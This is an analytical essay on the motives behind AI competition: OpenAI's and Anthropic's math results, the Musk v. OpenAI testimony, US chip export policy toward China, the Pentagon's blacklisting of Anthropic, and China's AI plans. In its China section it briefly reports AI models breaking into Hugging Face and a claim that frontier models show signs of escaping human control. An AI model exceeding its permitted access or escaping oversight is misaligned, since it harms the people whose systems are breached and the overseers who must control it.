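OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a better test of the prestige motive, because we know what prompted it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as it did for six other problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that a singularity can form.

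OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved major problems. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too." About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, which OpenAI said cost millions of dollars. They took about 88 hours, according to The Next Web. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

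The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to solve related problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. Both teams built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI said it had offered to publish at the same time as the pair and acknowledge that they were first. Buckmaster said Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had offered him two ways to share the credit, both of which would have removed Alpöge's name. Bubeck replied that he could not consider Alpöge an independent academic once he knew the pair had used Anthropic's models. He also apologised for asking Buckmaster, "Why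 would you ruin your career?"

If OpenAI had wanted only to advance science, the rumour should have made it less eager to spend millions, since someone else was apparently close to an answer. But getting credit depended on solving the problem in time. OpenAI could reply that the rumour was useful scientific news because it suggested that AI could now solve such problems. That would explain why OpenAI tried, but not why Alpöge's employer mattered when the two sides discussed authorship, if Buckmaster's account is right.

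Many mathematicians objected. On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of checking, attribution and shared understanding (Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*). One of them, Terence Tao, had warned that researchers might stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour could set off such an effort.

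According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems on 6 October, after its AI had attempted more than ten times as many. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results but expected people to find some once they understood the ideas. If OpenAI had mainly wanted publicity, it would probably have spread the announcements over several months. Releasing everything at once makes more sense for a company afraid of losing credit for being first, although the number of solutions was also an advertisement.

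### Two refutations on the same day

Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2^n possible settings. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for the problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm replaces c with a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, in proportion to log log n ÷ √(log n), so it beats any fixed c when n is large enough.

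Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found an algorithm on 16 October. Anthropic said its model had needed 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's first version was unreadable, so a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI still published before Anthropic, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

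Neither company can sell the algorithm, so any return has to come from what the result shows about the model. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version simply tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The ten-day wait suggests that being first was not the only motive. OpenAI could have secured priority on 17 October by publishing an unreadable proof with computer-checked steps. Anthropic also waited, then published the same theorem on the same day as OpenAI, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, or the two may have agreed on a date to avoid another dispute.

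Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want attention that day, because it filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. Earlier in the year, *AI #162* had noted that Anthropic was not competing to show off what unreleased models could do. It joined in when it was about to sell shares to the public. If it had wanted prestige all along, it might have joined sooner, though it may have had less to show in the spring or preferred to keep its abilities quiet.

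### Telling prestige from marketing

Most of these cases fit either motive.

| Case | Commercial reading | Prestige reading | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 on LMArena | Cheap publicity for a model Meta wanted developers to adopt | Meta wanted to be seen near the top | No; testing variants costs little |
| IMO announcement | The first report gets the most coverage | OpenAI wanted a famous milestone for itself | No; both explain the Saturday |
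| FrontierMath | Hard problems help research, and a record impresses buyers | OpenAI wanted the record on a famous test | No |
| Navier–Stokes | Buyers compare OpenAI with Anthropic | OpenAI could not bear Anthropic getting the credit | Not by cost; the dispute over Alpöge's name leans slightly towards prestige |
| 372 open problems | The number of results advertises the next model | OpenAI wanted priority across mathematics | Slightly favours prestige, because of the single release |
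| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic was about to sell shares | Neither wanted the other to have the result alone | Slightly favours the commercial reading for Anthropic |

The sums are too small to show whether being first was a motive in itself. If the Navier–Stokes proof cost $5 million, that was less than two hours of revenue for OpenAI, which was earning about $2 billion a month in March. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, so publicity that increased the price by 0.01% would have been worth about $8 million. A company that cared only about money could easily have judged these efforts worthwhile. Turning down a $1 million prize is equally weak evidence of motive for a company of OpenAI's size.

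The dispute with mathematicians may have been more damaging. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, an awkward admission for a company that sells to researchers. OpenAI probably misjudged how people would react. If it had expected this reaction and gone ahead anyway, that would be good evidence of a prestige motive.

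A clearer test would be a contest that customers and investors never hear about. If companies still spent millions to win it, marketing could not explain the spending. The 2026 First Proof contest was also public, but it came a little closer to this than the IMO. Eleven people set ten unpublished lemmas, or intermediate steps of larger proofs, and gave anyone a week to prove them. OpenAI and Google both posted answers to all ten, and five of OpenAI's and six of Google's appeared to be correct (Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

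### What OpenAI's founders wanted

The court case Musk v. OpenAI gives a better view of the founders' own motives. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. The case made private emails and diaries public, and a jury in Oakland heard testimony in spring 2026. Much of the material dates from before OpenAI had a product, so the founders weren't writing to please customers, although they did have donors and recruits to win over. Lawyers on each side also selected material that would make the other look bad.

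OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" in a disagreement over whether humans should come before machines (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The Verge (2026) described Hassabis as someone Musk and other OpenAI leaders constantly feared. In 2017, Altman was warning intelligence officials about a Chinese project, but the founders' emails from that time that have since been published were about DeepMind. Neither side in the lawsuit had much reason to produce emails about China, so there may be some that haven't been published.

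Fear of DeepMind is different from a wish for fame. Someone who only fears a rival's control should be content if another trustworthy group builds advanced AI first, or if nobody does. Someone who wants power can do without fame but needs a majority of the votes, which someone who wants fame may not need.

Musk's former colleagues say he wanted voting control of OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting in 2017 after the others refused him absolute control, and that Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him (TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026)). Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his control to pass to his children when he died (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Passing control to his children would add little to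 Musk's fame, and is more than he would need to keep AGI out of Google's hands.

One remark suggests that Musk wanted recognition. Brockman recalled that Musk had seemed open to Altman becoming chief executive but then said that "people needed to know he was in charge" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). But Musk may have wanted this to secure control, since people obey a leader more readily if they know who it is.

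All this testimony comes from the people Musk was suing. He presented himself as a defender of AI safety, and OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Both claims can be true, since someone who believes that AGI is dangerous and trusts only himself with it will want control for the sake of safety.

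The other founders had mixed motives too. Altman testified that the founders believed no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In a September 2017 email, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to Musk's terms on the same grounds, writing that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Brockman testified that the mission always came first for him, but he had also asked in his diary what would take him to $1 billion.

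Musk helped found OpenAI so that Google would not be alone at the frontier. He left its board in 2018 and, unable to control OpenAI, launched xAI five years later. In 2025 he offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI, and Altman suggested that he was trying to slow down a competitor (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). Musk and the others involved all said they feared a race, but mistrust among them led to two more leading developers, OpenAI and xAI, alongside Google.

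## Does the US government treat AI as a contest with China?

OpenAI's founders worried mostly about Google, while the US government's strategy documents describe a race between countries. American officials have talked for years about beating China. But the government has also licensed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for sale to Chinese companies, so its statements need checking against its actions.

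### What is there to win?

The central document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". The White House declares a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The ecosystem is the chips, models and applications that customers build on, so the plan treats market share as the route to power. The White House also says the bottleneck today is slow adoption of AI by hospitals and other large organisations, not a shortage of good models. This emphasis suggests that the government's main fear was not that China would reach AGI first.

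The plan rarely names China, though it does discuss the country's fast-growing electricity grid, its influence in international standards bodies and the political slant of its models. President Trump's foreword mentions "global competitors", and later passages mention adversaries and rivals. OpenAI's submission for the plan had mentioned China far more often. Officials are more direct when they speak. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

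Trump's later orders still use the language of dominance. In November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) set up a programme of AI for science on the grounds that America was in "a race for global technology dominance". A month later, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) linked his campaign against state AI laws to security and "dominance across many domains". The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is more defensive, committing the government to hardening computer systems and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

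Prestige is part of the government's motive. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The government adopted the grander name before defining it. An official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race that the country intends to win but names no rival. That fits the prestige motive better than it fits fear of China. But officials give up almost nothing by changing a name, so the change is weak evidence of how much they value prestige when it conflicts with money or security.

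We can't tell from these documents whether security, market share or standing comes first, because their drafters assume that the three goals go together. The goals conflict, for example, when Nvidia wants to sell chips to Alibaba.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

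Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, found nothing in the commission's report to support him. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend racing for it. It defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear what would have counted as success. Obsolete compares the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

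This is a good criticism of the report, but it doesn't prove that Helberg was wrong. The commission may have had better evidence than it printed, and DeepSeek released R1 only two months later. But R1 was evidence of a strong Chinese company, and only a Chinese state programme to build AGI would have justified a Manhattan Project.

The nearest thing Washington has created to a government AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. His order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is to use AI in research on materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy, not to reach AGI before China.

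### Chips for China

Export controls are the clearest case of Washington treating China as an opponent, because they cost American companies sales. The Biden administration introduced broad limits on advanced chip exports to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

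The Commerce Department then stopped rejecting H200 sales to China by default and, in January 2026, began reviewing them case by case. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two chipmakers had asked to sell, according to figures later released by a House committee and described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). At least 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

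Few of the H200 chips seem to have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because China admitted the chips only under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips by November.

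The government's cut of these sales would raise little money by federal standards. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, all 879,868 chips would sell for $26.4 billion, and a 25% share would be $6.6 billion, or roughly 0.1% of federal revenue. The chipmakers would have kept the other $19.8 billion. Actual receipts must have been much smaller, because so few chips were exported. If the motive was commercial, it was mainly to help Nvidia and AMD rather than to raise revenue.

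Supporters of the sales also cite rivalry with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which would leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. China's reluctance to admit the chips suggests that its officials feared this outcome. But the sales would also have eased the chip shortage that Anthropic says holds Chinese developers back. Lutnick's argument makes much more sense if the contest is over whose chips the world uses than if it is over who builds the most powerful model.

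A November 2026 rule is more consistent with rivalry over AI models. Chinese companies had been avoiding the controls by renting American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

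Events may have forced the government to act. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating over the possible diversion of chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed. When Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the new rule, it said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In October Trump had given a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" the job of coordinating AI policy, according to ANI's *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026), but the two departments evidently still argued over chips. Even Bessent, the more hawkish side, said within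 a week that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

### Which policies depend on China?

Most of the US government's other AI policies would make sense even without a Chinese rival. The last column of the table is a judgement about what the government would do if China had no AI industry.

| Policy | Fit with rivalry | Fit with commercial promotion | Without China? |
|---|---|---|---|
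| Chip controls, including on remote access | Strong: they deny Chinese developers computing power | Weak: American chipmakers lose sales | Unlikely |
| H20 and H200 sales | Mixed: they might keep China dependent, but they strengthen its developers | Strong | Yes, with fewer conditions |
| Exports of American AI to allies | Good: they keep customers from Chinese suppliers | Strong | Yes, with less diplomatic effort |
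| Faster permits and more power | Good: China is expanding its grid quickly | Strong | Yes |
| Action against state AI laws | Moderate: the laws burden American firms more than Chinese ones | Strong | Probably |
| Defence contracts | Good, though other adversaries matter too | Weak: the sums are small | Yes, but perhaps fewer |

The administration's policy on permits and power shows how hard it is to separate the motives. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed exempting many data-centre projects from detailed environmental review, fast-tracking others and opening federal land to them. It justified this partly by pointing to the growth of China's grid. But the administration wanted more power stations anyway. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, six months before the plan, and the plan itself promised to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma".

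In 2025 the AI industry and its allies asked Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements from the campaign warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. Many of those senators regularly warn about China, so the China argument was not enough to make them override their own states. Three weeks later, the Action Plan proposed withholding some federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules but accepted their right to pass "prudent" ones. Trump went further in December, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

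### Removing restraints or adding money

The US government might speed up AI mainly by removing restraints. Deregulation is the first item in the Action Plan. In the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), Trump attributes the American lead partly to refusing to stifle industry with "overly burdensome regulation". Arbel and Tokson also quote Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly in military AI is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want.

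However, the restraints that Washington has removed so far were light. Biden's order imposed basic safety reporting on developers, and revoking it is unlikely to have brought any model forward by much. California, New York and Illinois have their own disclosure laws. Congress might have passed a stronger restraint, such as a federal licensing law, if nobody had been worried about China. The lack of such a law could be the rivalry's largest effect, but nobody can measure it, and Congress has also failed to regulate many industries that have no Chinese competitors. Faster permits probably do more to speed up construction, although data centres also need local approval, grid connections and equipment that a federal waiver can't supply.

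Rivalry also shapes federal research. The Genesis Mission brings together 15 federal agencies, the national laboratories and private companies. Trump's order told the Energy Department to identify supercomputers and cloud services that the programme could use, and to catalogue suitable datasets within 120 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. Much of this repurposes existing public resources. The Action Plan also recommends research programmes, including one on understanding and controlling AI systems, but gives them no budgets. Federal spending on AI research is so small compared with the big companies' capital expenditure that even a sharp increase would do little to speed up frontier AI.

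Public money could become more important, according to a paper from Chatham House, a British think tank. If investors lost faith in AI, governments might step in for strategic reasons and keep spending high for longer than the market would. The author calls the paper's conclusions speculative. For now, removing restraints seems to matter more than public money, mainly because the sums are so small.

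The rivalry also slows AI development in some ways. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers, as intended. The White House's Action Plan called for government experts to test American frontier models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because it expected adversaries to have equally capable models soon. Fear of China is a reason for that testing, but the plan relies on partnership with developers and does not require them to wait for the results.

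### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Shared fear of China is not enough to align companies with the state. Anthropic's leaders are among the most hawkish in the industry on chip exports to China, and the company signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but within eight months the Pentagon had classed it as a risk to national security.

The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March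 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

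On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not ruled by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

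A Pentagon official could argue that rivalry with China is why the military needs reliable suppliers, since a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker reserves the right to refuse. That is a serious argument for ending the contract. It is weaker for the designation, which also bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, and the California judge concluded that the Pentagon had acted to punish criticism. A government that put the contest with China above everything else would be slow to blacklist one of its own leading developers, though the Pentagon may have felt able to do so because it also had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

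Anthropic's refusal is also evidence of its motives. The contract was small relative to its revenue, but the designation threatened its business with every defence contractor, and Amodei still refused after Hegseth's ultimatum. A geopolitical motive for that is hard to see, and the commercial case was doubtful at best. The mission motive explains it more easily, although Anthropic may also have gained some goodwill among customers and recruits. The two sides never disputed how fast Anthropic should build its next model, so a company can race hard on capabilities while refusing some of the uses its government wants most.

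### Is there a finish line?

In the Action Plan, the White House compares the AI race with the space race, which the United States won by landing on the Moon. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that AI competition has no equivalent moment. Military leads are temporary because rivals copy what works, and AI is easier to copy than most weapons. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Commercial leads are fragile too, since customers can switch to another model. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival or threatening it into submission, which is not what most people mean by winning a race. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat.

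People who expect a decisive advantage can reply that a race needs no finish line if a temporary lead can become permanent. They usually have recursive self-improvement in mind. If AI capability, on some scale, doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. The follower is still six months behind, but it might be helpless during those months, and the leader could use them to sabotage the follower's data centres or neutralise its weapons.

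Arbel and Tokson accept that exponential growth could make a lead durable, but they doubt that it will happen, because returns to technology usually diminish and each further improvement in a model has so far required many times the previous computing power. They expect hardware and electricity to become the limit even if AI does its own research. A hardware limit would support their opponents' case more than they acknowledge, because export controls on chips could then preserve an American lead even after every algorithm had leaked. They concede that leads in building the machines that make the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because the manufacturing skill is hard to copy. Whether an American lead can last therefore depends largely on how much progress comes from chips, which a government can withhold, rather than from ideas, which spread.

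The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprints, asks what the winner would do with the lead, supposing it lasted a year. It could attack the rival's AI programme, try to buy the rival off, or enjoy the economic growth until the rival caught up. The United States alone had the atomic bomb for four years after 1945 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so AI could not easily disable them, and that a China that expected to lose its deterrent might strike first. A far more capable AI might find options that nobody has thought of, but hoping for that is not a strategy, and the lead may be too short to test it. By Anthropic's estimate, the American lead may be well short of the three years that Amodei imagined.

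The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to China, which is some indication that officials expect a long contest over customers and standards. A government convinced that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world for good should not sell its rival such chips at any price.

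## Is China racing for the same thing?

China's government has been slow to let in the chips that Washington approved for sale, even though Chinese AI developers are short of them. That is odd behaviour for a country racing to build AGI. It makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants something else from AI, or wants AGI but is in less of a hurry. Government plans and company behaviour provide partly conflicting evidence about China's aims.

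### What the plans ask for

China has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and promised to build a "first-mover advantage". It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

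The council set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. It also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, improve care for an ageing population and help officials maintain social stability, partly by tracking shifts in public mood.

The 2017 plan is good evidence of a geopolitical motive, but weak evidence that China wanted AGI. The State Council wanted China to lead in AI, whatever form the technology took. It published the plan five years before ChatGPT, when the Chinese successes it could cite were in speech and image recognition.

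In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, the State Council set targets for how widely people use AI, with smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones, connected cars and home appliances, so China could make much of this progress as people replaced their phones, even if no Chinese laboratory reached the frontier. The council also promised support for AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source software. A related policy on manufacturing, translated by CSET, calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose models in industry.

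China's legislature approved the current five-year plan in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that it is the first since the United States restricted chip sales. The drafters describe "fierce international competition" abroad and weak demand at home, and they present AI as part of the answer to both. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) says China is promising "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum computing and other fields. But in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on core technologies promises "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and similar bottlenecks. AI comes under the next heading, with quantum technology, biotechnology and energy.

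AGI appears in one clause of the plan's chapter on computing and algorithms, where the government promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A government that had made AGI its central goal would presumably have written more about it, although a secret programme would not appear in a published plan.

### The AI law and the warning in Qiushi

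On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a model's whole life cycle. Commission official Wang Ruomeng also wanted developers to disclose risks and incidents, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). In the same speech he promised regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under looser rules, and transition periods to make compliance easier. Wang told reporters that practical applications should drive innovation, starting with dangerous work such as mining and disaster relief (Han, 2026, *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案*).

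China still has no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes, although the State Council began work on one in 2023. At a press conference in July, the National Development and Reform Commission had already promised to speed up the law, and its spokesman cited the trillion-parameter models of DeepSeek and Moonshot as signs of national progress (IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026)). China does regulate AI developers through narrower rules, including a requirement to register algorithms. But nothing in the commission's statements suggests that it wants them to build less capable models.

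The strongest official language about danger appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

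Qing's essay also attacks "individual countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. Its remedies, reprinted in Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), include firm safety limits, human control of AI and room for industry to experiment. An earlier article on the journal's website, Zhong's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), responded to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It blamed the American habit of leaving safety to the market and said the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI. Such warnings make China look responsible beside the United States, which is useful to Beijing even if the fear behind them is real. Fear of an intelligence explosion also does not predict what a government will do, since one might slow down while another might try to get there first.

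### What drives the companies

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, talks about AGI much as American founders do. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that AGI was the company's goal and that Chinese AI could not follow others forever. He was not looking for investors, because DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This sounds like a mission motive with some national pride. It is fairly credible, since he had less reason than most founders to tell investors what they wanted to hear.

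Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary aim in AI. That September he called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the eventual goal. In the same speech, he predicted that only a handful of giant cloud platforms would serve the world. He may well believe all of this, but Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it also has a commercial reason to want its shareholders to believe it.

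Domestic competition explains much of what these companies do from month to month. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had cut their own prices, though no American rival had forced them to. Alibaba cut one model's price by 97%, and Baidu made two models free. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the companies compete with one another "just to survive". He reports that Z.ai earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, while MiniMax earns about 70% from selling access to its models abroad.

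Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising roughly $560 million and $620 million. Anthropic's share sale raised about 70 times as much as the two together. Spending on data centres is similarly unequal.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (cloud and AI) | 380 billion yuan, or $53 billion | Three years from 2025 | $18 billion |
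| ByteDance | 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion | 2026, as reported in December 2025 | $23 billion |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026 | $220 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | 2026 | $730 billion |

The two Chinese plans total about $41 billion a year. Both date from 2025, and Wu has said that Alibaba will exceed its figure, but the two companies would have to spend about 18 times as much to match what the four American companies expect to spend. This gap is weaker evidence about their ambitions than it looks, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has fewer ways to spend $200 billion, however much it wants AGI.

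### The case that China mainly wants AI in use

Several writers argue that the two countries are after different things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers also want world-class models but compete mainly on efficiency, winning users and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. It says AGI comes up less often, with Liang and Wu among the exceptions. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke went further in 2025, writing that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports.

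The evidence on efficiency is the weakest part of this case, because a laboratory that wanted AGI but was short of chips would use the same techniques as Chinese developers. These developers rely heavily on the mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them at a time, or 3.7%, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026). Developers also save memory through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. A model the size of Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

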